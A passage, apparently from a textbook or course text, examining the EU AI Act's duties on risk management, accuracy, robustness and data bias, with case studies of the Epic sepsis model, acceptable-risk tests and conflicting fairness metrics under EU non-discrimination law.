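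His conclusion was about relying on principles alone, which the EU no longer does. The argument remains strong against voluntary codes but is weaker against the AI Act. The problem of contested concepts still applies wherever the Act uses a threshold like "appropriate".

### Does a code of ethics change what developers do?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a professional code affects decisions by 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it rested on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and saw a short version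 of the code. Everyone then read eleven short scenarios, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers, and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, among students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page about the company. A news story seemed to matter more. Some students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and none of these students was willing to write similar software. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a follow-up comparison and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

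The experiment cannot show that codes are useless. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, which probably made the two groups more alike. The groups were too small to detect a modest effect, and some scenarios left little room for improvement. In a scenario about taking code home, 32 of the 34 students without the ethics code chose the safer option. Nobody faced a penalty, and a meta-analysis cited by Mittelstadt found that codes affect behaviour only when organisations embed them in their culture and enforce them.

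Later research on practitioners has looked more at the organisations they work in. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics when teams were under pressure to launch, and found it hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and they took personal risks by raising problems. Interviews cannot show how common these difficulties are, but they suggest why a developer who knows a code of ethics may still be unable to follow it.

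### Counting the duties for high-risk systems

Legal duties, unlike codes, carry sanctions, but they vary in how directly they address a danger. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern risks specific to AI. The researchers work at Siemens, and two of them also work at the Technical University of Munich.

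They began by splitting Articles 8 to 15 into single requirements, using an international standard for writing engineering requirements. They treated each numbered point as a candidate and divided it further if it contained several obligations, usually marked by separate uses of "shall". This gave 111 candidates. They then removed four from Article 8, which only says that the other articles apply, seven that were only permissions, six addressed to bodies such as the Commission, and seven that only introduced a list. This left 87 requirements.

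Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the 87 into three categories. A requirement could directly address an AI-specific risk, prescribe a process, or call for a document or disclosure. The raters practised on 21 requirements and refined their instructions until they agreed well enough. They could assign a second category to a requirement, and they marked each choice as low, medium or high confidence. The score of a category *c* for a given requirement was

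score(*c*) = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + *w*₄*r*₄

where *r* is 1 if the rater chose that category and 0 if not, and *w* is 0.33, 0.66 or 1 according to confidence. The category with the highest score won. If two raters chose "process" with high confidence and two chose "risk" with medium confidence, for example, process won by 2 to 1.32. The raters settled ties by discussion.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
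| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **87** | **27** | **40** | **20** |

Only 31 per cent of the requirements directly address an AI-specific risk, while 46 per cent address processes and 23 per cent address documentation. The researchers also compiled a list of 40 sources of risk from the raters' notes. Of these, 17 concern data, 13 concern the way people and systems interact, and 10 concern technical weaknesses such as manipulated training data. The researchers found no explicit treatment of some well-known problems, including distribution shift, where a system meets conditions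 unlike those in its training data.

The raters agreed reasonably well, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was lowest, at 0.61, for the AI-specific risks, which matter most to the study, and one pair of raters reached only 0.46 on that category. All four raters came from the same institution, so their agreement shows that people can apply the instructions consistently, but lawyers might well sort the requirements differently. The study covers the text before the 2026 amendment and leaves out the deployer's duties in Articles 26 and 27.

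The percentages also depend on how the Act is written. The provider's duty to give its name and contact details counts as much as the duty to make it possible to stop the system. Article 13 lists the contents of the instructions for use point by point, which inflates the documentation total. If its fourteen documentation requirements counted as one, the share addressing AI-specific risks would rise from 31 to a little over 36 per cent. The limits of the categories are clearest in Article 9, which obliges providers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, yet all eighteen of its requirements count as process.

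### Is a majority of process duties a defect?

Schnitzer and colleagues regard the pattern as normal for EU product law, where legislators set general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. They read Article 9 as deliberately leaving providers to find the particular risks of their systems, with the risks named in other articles as only a minimum. This approach is sensible because legislators in 2024 could not have listed every way a ranking system might fail in 2028, and a single error limit would make little sense for both a CV filter and a medical device. Records also give an authority something to inspect after a complaint.

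The objection is that a provider can complete a process without improving its product. The vendor could hold every required review, record that its system ranks older applicants lower, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and file the report. Mittelstadt notes that people often follow professional codes in letter rather than spirit, and a legal checklist encourages the same behaviour. Delegation also leaves providers and standards committees to decide what counts as fair enough, which is partly a political question. Albayrakoglu and Aydin review related criticisms by legal scholars, including that the Act conflates trustworthy AI with AI whose risks someone has judged acceptable, and that it focuses on technical compliance with too little attention to fairness and imbalances of power.

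Letting providers decide questions of method, such as how to test a system or what to log, seems sensible because they know their products better than legislators do. Letting them also set the threshold and check their own work is harder to defend. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. In those cases, the process duties depend heavily on standards that define an acceptable result and on authorities that examine the system's performance as well as its documentation.

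## Safety and acceptable risk

Engineers usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. No useful machine is free of all risk, so anyone who calls a system safe is judging how much risk people should have to accept.

Safety is easily confused with accuracy, reliability, robustness and security, which are narrower properties. Suppose a hospital ward uses an AI alarm to track patients' vital signs and alert the nurses when someone is getting dangerously worse. The alarm is accurate if it is usually right about who is in danger, and reliable if it runs night after night without breaking down. It is robust if it still works when a sensor slips or the ward fills with unusually ill patients, and secure if an intruder cannot tamper with it. These properties all help, but they do not guarantee safety. Even an accurate alarm is dangerous if nobody is free to answer it, and a mediocre one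 may do little harm if the nurses keep up their usual rounds.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition comes from product safety, where engineers developed it mostly for physical injuries such as burns and electric shocks. The Act extends it to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. A system that ranks job applicants cannot physically injure anyone, but it can treat an applicant unfairly, so its vendor must assess how likely and how severe that unfair treatment would be.

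### The risk management cycle

Under Article 9, a provider must manage risks throughout a system's life, reviewing and updating its work regularly. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the cycle has four steps:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The vendor might find that its software ranks people with career breaks too low.
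2. It estimates and evaluates the risks under intended use and also under reasonably foreseeable misuse. An employer might, for example, use the ranking software to choose which existing staff to dismiss.
3. It evaluates further risks that appear in data from actual use.
4. It adopts measures against the risks.

The fourth step mentions only the risks from the first step, which concern intended use. It is more sensible to read it as covering misuse too, because paragraph 5 of the article covers risks "identified and evaluated" in the whole cycle, including misuse. Read alone, the fourth step would let the vendor study the misuse of its software and then do nothing about it.

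Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the provider is not responsible for a shortage of jobs. This limit could also exclude a serious danger that no reasonable change to the product would reduce, in which case the provider should perhaps not sell the product.

A provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The vendor could remove graduation dates from the data its software uses (design), add a warning that appears when hardly any older applicants reach the top thirty (control), and explain in the manual which jobs the software suits (information). Design has priority because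 it works even if the recruiter is tired or has not read the manual.

Providers must test a system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Otherwise, a provider could run many tests and report only those the system passed. Proving a very low failure rate can take an impractical number of trials, and this problem is most serious for automated driving. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

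When the provider has done all this, Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgment or by what test. In practice, the vendor makes it for the ranking system.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. It sets no numerical thresholds for them. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

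Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. A provider may achieve this robustness with backups or fail-safe plans. For instance, the hospital alarm could call a nurse whenever it loses a sensor's signal, instead of assuming the patient is well.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the gaps in this wording. The Act does not define accuracy or consistent performance. It is also unclear how "appropriate" robustness in the first paragraph fits with the requirement in the fourth that systems be "as resilient as possible". A provider could reasonably stop at an appropriate level, but "as possible" suggests that it must make every improvement it can.

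Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Applicants whom the ranking software ranks low are rarely hired. If the software keeps learning from hiring decisions, it has little data showing that those applicants would have done well, so it ranks similar people low again. Providers of systems that continue to learn after sale must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. The duty clearly covers software that updates itself, but it is less certain whether it covers a fixed model that the vendor retrains once a year.

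Cybersecurity means protecting a system from deliberate interference by unauthorised people. Article 15 names several attacks specific to AI. Attackers can corrupt the training data (data poisoning) or a ready-made component that the developer builds on (model poisoning). They can also extract confidential information from the model, or craft inputs that cause mistakes, as when an applicant hides text in a CV to raise her rank. Schnitzer and colleagues observe that the Act covers these attacks in more detail than accuracy or robustness.

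The 2026 amendment did not change the text of either article, but it added an easier way to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a high-risk system counts as meeting those requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. This rule does not cover accuracy or robustness.

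### Three tests of acceptable risk

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have made providers reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, trace this phrase to EU rules on medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that let device manufacturers take cost into account. The international standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The industry group for the organisations that certify devices replied that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document.

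The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead, and the final Act uses this phrase. Parliament also wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant, but neither addition is in the final Article 9. The article calls for "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance" between requirements, so a provider can argue that cost is still relevant, though this will remain uncertain until the Court of Justice rules on it.

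There are three common tests for deciding how much residual risk (the risk left after protective measures) is acceptable. The first is technical feasibility which, read literally, requires every measure that engineers can make work, whatever the price. Under the second, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a provider may omit a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Some risk managers accept a greater disproportion as the risk grows, so they must spend more per unit of risk on a possible disaster than on a minor hazard. The third test requires only that a new system be no worse than existing practice. French rail safety rules, for example, have long used this comparison.

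An invented example shows how far the tests can differ. A hospital wants to replace half of its night rounds with the AI alarm. Its nurses now miss 30 emergencies per 10,000 patients. The manufacturer can build the alarm in three versions, each adding a feature to the one before.

| Version | Missed emergencies per 10,000 patients | Extra cost per 10,000 patients | Extra cost per emergency no longer missed |
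| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic alarm | 20 | – | – |
| With a second sensor | 12 | €400,000 | €50,000 |
| With continuous blood analysis too | 11 | €20 million | €20 million |

The basic alarm passes the existing-practice test, because 20 missed emergencies is fewer than 30. For ALARP, suppose the manufacturer values avoiding a missed emergency at €1 million and considers a cost grossly disproportionate if it is more than ten times that value. The manufacturer must then add the second sensor, which costs €50,000 per emergency avoided, but not the blood analysis, which costs €20 million. A literal test of technical feasibility requires the blood analysis as well. The alarm is therefore acceptable with 20, 12 or 11 missed emergencies, depending on the test.

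The existing-practice test can also be the strictest of the three. At a second hospital with more nurses, the staff miss only 10 emergencies per 10,000 patients. Every version of the alarm would miss more, so the hospital should keep its rounds, even though the manufacturer could satisfy the other two tests by adding the required features. Comparing totals can also hide a shift of harm from one group of patients to another, for instance if the alarm works badly for people who are missing from its training data.

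Each test has a weakness. If a product is compared with existing practice and that practice is poor, the manufacturer can leave out a cheap improvement. In this example, the improvement would prevent eight missed emergencies. ALARP depends on the value placed on avoiding a harm and the multiple that counts as gross disproportion, and both numbers are open to dispute. With a multiple of 25 instead of 10, the manufacturer would have to include the blood analysis.

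Technical feasibility is a poor test if a manufacturer applies it to one hazard at a time, even though it seems to avoid such judgements. An alarm that sounds constantly for every patient is easy to build and never misses an emergency, but it is useless. Fraser and Bello y Villarino similarly point out that if safety were all that mattered, everyone would drive at five kilometres an hour. They prefer tests that openly weigh costs and benefits, and suggest ALARP as a compromise because it still strongly favours precaution.

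ALARP looks like the best of the three for an individual safety measure, and a comparison with existing practice is a useful check on the whole product. Someone must still judge whether the product is safe enough to sell, because it may remain too dangerous after the manufacturer has taken every reasonable measure, or even every feasible one.

### The Epic sepsis model

All these tests assume that the provider knows roughly how often its system fails. That assumption can be badly wrong, as it was for a sepsis model widely used in American hospitals. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold the model, which gave each patient a regularly updated risk score. Epic had developed and tested it on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, according to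 Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against hospital records at Michigan Medicine. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

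Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Alerts matter most for patients whom doctors have overlooked, and the model identified just 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

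Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought Epic had answered a less useful question.

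Epic disputed the findings and argued that a higher alert threshold would suit clinicians better (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. It also could not have changed the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

Later studies of the same model helped to explain the result. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the researchers counted predictions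 from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62 per cent when they used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model's inputs probably included tests and treatments, so its predictions partly repeated what doctors already suspected.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patient data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it after deployment in four US health systems, over 227,091 encounters. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the old version's at every site. The AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting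 sepsis, so the new model does not rely only on those signs.

Performance still varied widely between sites. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those settings, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients with an alert had sepsis. For a prediction covering the next twelve hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives. It also counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so it missed untreated cases. The alerts may have influenced which patients received these tests and drugs. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

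Under Article 15, Epic would have had to declare the model's accuracy, but it had already reported an AUC, which was of little help to a hospital that did not know how Epic had defined sepsis. A useful declaration would have to include that definition, the patients on whom the developer measured accuracy, and the point in their stay at which it did so. Article 9's duty to evaluate data from actual use addresses the problem more directly, but it works only if the provider collects data that can reveal the model's errors. In the 2021 study, a hospital's own researchers collected that data.

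### Can anyone calculate a risk to rights?

Harms to fundamental rights are harder to fit into a definition of risk based on probability and severity than harms researchers can count, such as missed cases of sepsis. Many organisations rate probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. Suppose the ranking software misreads CVs in a format that many blind applicants use, and shuts most of them out. The vendor rates the severity 5 but the probability 1, because few applicants are blind. The software also sends a confusing confirmation email that mildly annoys nearly every applicant, which the vendor rates 1 for severity and 5 for probability. Both risks score 5, even though the first is probably unlawful discrimination.

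The arithmetic is faulty even for physical injuries, because the ratings only rank harms. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Rights pose a deeper problem. A right is supposed to protect a person from losing out just because the total benefit to others is large enough, so adding up everyone's gains and losses misses the point of having one. The probability of harm is often unknown too, since rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and may never complain. Irigoyen and colleagues call AI risks "abstract and multidimensional" and say that they depend even on how the assessor defines risk.

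The Act partly answers this objection, because it refers to a "combination" of probability and severity and never mentions multiplication. A provider could deal with all severe harms first and use probability only to rank harms of similar severity. Refusing to estimate risk would not help, because the vendor has a limited number of engineers and must still decide which fault to fix first. Without an explicit estimate, it will rely on an unstated one.

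Defenders of risk assessment can also point out that courts already weigh rights. Most fundamental rights allow some restrictions, and judges ask how serious an interference is and whether its purpose justifies it. But judges have constitutional authority to do this, and they usually hear both sides first. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that the weighing is difficult even for judges, and that a company doing it before selling a product has a commercial interest in the answer that costs it less.

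These replies justify using probability and severity to set priorities, but not to declare a violation acceptable because it scores low. If the ranking software discriminates against blind applicants in a way that equality law prohibits, the discrimination is unlawful however few of them apply, and Article 9 does not permit the vendor to accept it as residual risk.

When the law does not clearly prohibit a harm, much depends on who judges whether the risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want affected groups to have a say and regulators to give detailed guidance, because standards bodies consist largely of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Providers seem to need the guidance too. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights that draws on interviews with developers, sellers and users of AI, describes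 practical guidance on the AI Act as "much-needed".

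## Fairness and discrimination

A vendor can measure how its product treats different groups, but the measurements do not show whether a difference is unlawful. Bias is a systematic difference between groups in a system's data or outputs. It can be harmless or even correct, as when a health system recommends breast screening mostly to women. Discrimination is unequal treatment or effect on a protected ground, such as sex or ethnic origin, that the law does not accept as justified.

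Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that EU law recognises two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination is adverse treatment based on a protected attribute, as when an employer deducts points from every woman's application. Indirect discrimination arises when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. For example, Lufthansa's minimum height of 1.65 metres for pilots, which came before a German court in 2016, did not mention sex, but more women than men are shorter than that.

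Algorithms mostly discriminate through proxies, according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026). A vendor can delete sex from its data and still rank women lower, because career breaks and part-time jobs carry much of the same information. Deleting sex from the data also makes the discrimination harder to detect.

Four EU directives prohibit discrimination. Protection is widest for racial and ethnic origin, covering work, welfare, education, and goods and services. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, the directives cover only work. An employer therefore has to consider all these grounds, as well as sex. A bank that marks down older borrowers does not breach the directives, though national law may forbid it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the list of grounds is closed and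 that the EU's Court of Justice has not explicitly recognised intersectional discrimination, which is based on a combination of grounds. For example, a system could be fair on average to women and to Black applicants, yet consistently mark down Black women.

### Three measures of fairness

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the applicant-ranking system itself shortlists or rejects each person, and the employer can later find out who would have been suitable. Every applicant then falls into one of four categories.

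| | Shortlisted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Unsuitable | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The most common fairness measures compare these counts between groups.

| Measure | What must be the same in each group | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal selection rates | The share of applicants whom the system shortlists | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
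| Equal error rates | The share of unsuitable applicants shortlisted (false positive rate, FPR) and of suitable applicants rejected (false negative rate, FNR) | FPR = FP / (FP + TN); FNR = FN / (FN + TP) |
| Equal predictive value | The share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable (positive predictive value, PPV) | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) |

Each measure seems reasonable on its own. Equal selection rates give both groups the same chance of an interview. Equal error rates mean that the system is as likely to misjudge a candidate from one group as an equally suitable candidate from the other. Equal predictive value means that shortlisted candidates from both groups are equally likely to be suitable.

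### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a system generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups if the groups differ in their base rate, here the share of suitable applicants.

Take a group of *n* applicants with a base rate of *p*. It contains *pn* suitable people and (1 − *p*)*n* unsuitable people. The system shortlists all the suitable ones except those it wrongly rejects, so TP = *pn*(1 − FNR). A fraction PPV of the shortlist is suitable and the remaining 1 − PPV is not, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing FP by the number of unsuitable people gives

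FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the second and third factors are too. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ. The conflict does not arise if a system never shortlists an unsuitable person, because its false positive rate is then zero in every group, but real systems make mistakes.

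In the hiring example, suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are suitable. The system has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
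| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The formula gives the same result, a false positive rate of 0.20 for group A (1 × 0.25 × 0.8) and 0.05 for group B (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8).

The employer would call this system fair because four in five shortlisted people are suitable, whichever group they come from. A suitable applicant from group B might agree, since her chance of being shortlisted is 80 per cent, the same as in group A. An unsuitable applicant from group B could complain that unsuitable applicants from group A are four times as likely to be shortlisted. An organisation representing group B would call the system unfair because it shortlists a smaller share of that group's applicants.

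US practice would give that organisation some support. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies published in 1978 as a rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is 40 per cent of group A's. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes how US guidance applies the same comparison to algorithms under the Civil Rights Act.

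Correcting one measure worsens another. To equalise both error rates at 20 per cent, the vendor would have to shortlist 160 unsuitable people from group B instead of 40. Only half the people on group B's shortlist would then be suitable, and the group's selection rate would be 32 per cent, still too low to meet the four-fifths rule. To meet that rule without changing group A's results, the system would have to shortlist 400 people from group B, although only 200 are suitable.

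All of this assumes that the base rates are accurate. In practice, "suitable" often means that a manager hired someone or rated them highly. If managers have underrated group B, its true base rate is above 20 per cent, and a system with equal predictive value reproduces their prejudice. One advantage of equal selection rates is that they do not depend on anyone's judgement of suitability. They are a poorer guide if the difference in base rates is real, for instance because fewer people in group B hold a licence that the job requires.

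The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score had about the same predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from the same data and found that both were right. The reoffending rate was 51 per cent among Black defendants and 39 per cent among white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive value was bound to have unequal error rates.

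### What Articles 10 and 4a require

The AI Act does not specify which of these measures to use. The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the provider's duty to look for harmful bias in training, validation and test data and to correct it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and place the system is intended for, so a vendor that trained its software on German CVs may need more data before selling it in Portugal. If a provider does not train a model, these duties cover only its test data.

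Representative data do not remove the conflict, because a data set can represent groups A and B perfectly and still contain the different base rates, 50 and 20 per cent, that cause it.

Imposing one measure on every high-risk system would ignore differences between uses. Chouldechova, for example, considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring but hard to defend for predicting reoffending. Without a required measure, however, a provider can choose whichever one its product already satisfies. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes a further difficulty with hiring tools that combine several vendors' components. If each vendor optimises for a different measure, the finished system may satisfy none of them, while every vendor can claim to have complied. New York City specifies selection rates for its bias audits, but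 a system can pass that comparison and still discriminate in other ways. Requiring providers to report all three measures would make it harder to hide an unfavourable result, and would leave open which measure matters most.

To look for ethnic bias, a provider usually has to know people's ethnic origin. The GDPR generally forbids organisations to process such "special categories" of data, which also include religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so a vendor can test for bias on those grounds under the ordinary data protection rules. For the special categories, the European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act in 2026, replacing a narrower permission in Article 10. A provider of a high-risk system may use such data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

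- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
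- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Providers can already rely on Article 4a to prepare for the high-risk rules. Its second paragraph extends the permission, on the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but expressly creates no duty to test. The employer may therefore check whether the ranking system disadvantages its own applicants from ethnic minorities, but Article 4a does not require it to.

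The permission will be hard to use. Few CVs state ethnic origin, so someone has to ask applicants, who may well refuse to tell a company that is about to assess them. The ban on sharing is also a difficulty, because the software belongs to a vendor that does not deal with the employers' applicants. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explores multi-party computation as a possible solution for hiring systems already in use. This method lets several organisations calculate a joint statistic without showing one another their data. It is still unclear whether this would satisfy Article 4a.

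### How a discrimination claim works

According to Wachter and colleagues, a claimant under non-discrimination law must show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it falls significantly on a protected group, and that it affects that group disproportionately compared with others in a similar situation. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer.

The employer can argue that the difference is unrelated to the protected ground. If it cannot, it can try to justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. In the example, it might argue that it needs suitable staff and that the system's shortlist is equally reliable for both groups. The claimant could reply that a practical skills test would find suitable people just as well with a smaller gap, which would make the ranking unnecessary. Direct discrimination, by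 contrast, is lawful only where legislation explicitly allows it, for example because of a genuine occupational requirement.

A rejected applicant who does not know what the software measured or how it ranked anyone else may struggle to shift the burden of proof to the employer. In *Meister*, the Court of Justice held that an employer did not have to give a rejected applicant information about the other candidates, though a refusal to provide relevant information can help to shift the burden.

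European courts have no four-fifths rule and seldom set a percentage. They use phrases such as "considerably more" women than men. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a rule requiring two years' employment, and the Court considered the gap too small to show indirect discrimination. In several other cases it looked only at the disadvantaged group, and found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 80 per cent or more of that group.

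The choice of comparison can decide a case. In the hiring example, group B makes up 800 of the 1,300 rejected applicants, or 62 per cent. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, once suggested that 60 per cent would probably be quite insufficient to support a claim. A court that looked only at the rejected group could therefore dismiss the claim, even though group B's selection rate is less than half of group A's.

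Now suppose group B is a minority with only 100 applicants, 20 of whom the system shortlists. Group B then makes up just 14 per cent of the rejected applicants, although each member has the same chance as before. Wachter and colleagues object that this test gives minorities less protection because they are minorities. They want courts to compare the disadvantaged and advantaged groups in full. The Court called this the "best approach" in *Seymour-Smith* but has not followed it consistently.

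### Can fairness be automated?

Wachter and colleagues use this case law to argue that nobody can fully automate fairness under EU law. Judges decide, case by case, which groups to compare, how large a disparity is too large, what evidence counts and whether the employer has a good justification. These choices are partly political, and legislators deliberately left them to the courts. A developer who builds a fairness test into software has to fix the measure and the threshold in advance for every case, and would therefore be making choices that only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make.

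They still want developers to produce statistics, as an early warning and as evidence for courts. They propose conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of rejected people with its share of accepted people, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Their example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In data from six departments, women made up 46 per cent of rejected applicants and 32 per cent of admitted applicants. Weighting the results by department changed these figures to 40 and 42 per cent, a slight advantage for women.

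Deciding which respects are relevant is difficult. If the ranking system's disparity between men and women disappears among applicants with equally long unbroken careers, experience may explain the disparity, or the system may be penalising women for career breaks. The statistic cannot show which. Wachter and colleagues would leave the choice of relevant respects to a judge, so this difficulty does not refute them, but it does limit how consistent a standard statistic can make assessments of discrimination.

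*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) argues that moral assumptions often remain implicit in both legal reasoning and fairness measures. A judge who looks only at the rejected group has also chosen a measure, perhaps without noticing, whereas a developer's formula is explicit enough for others to criticise.

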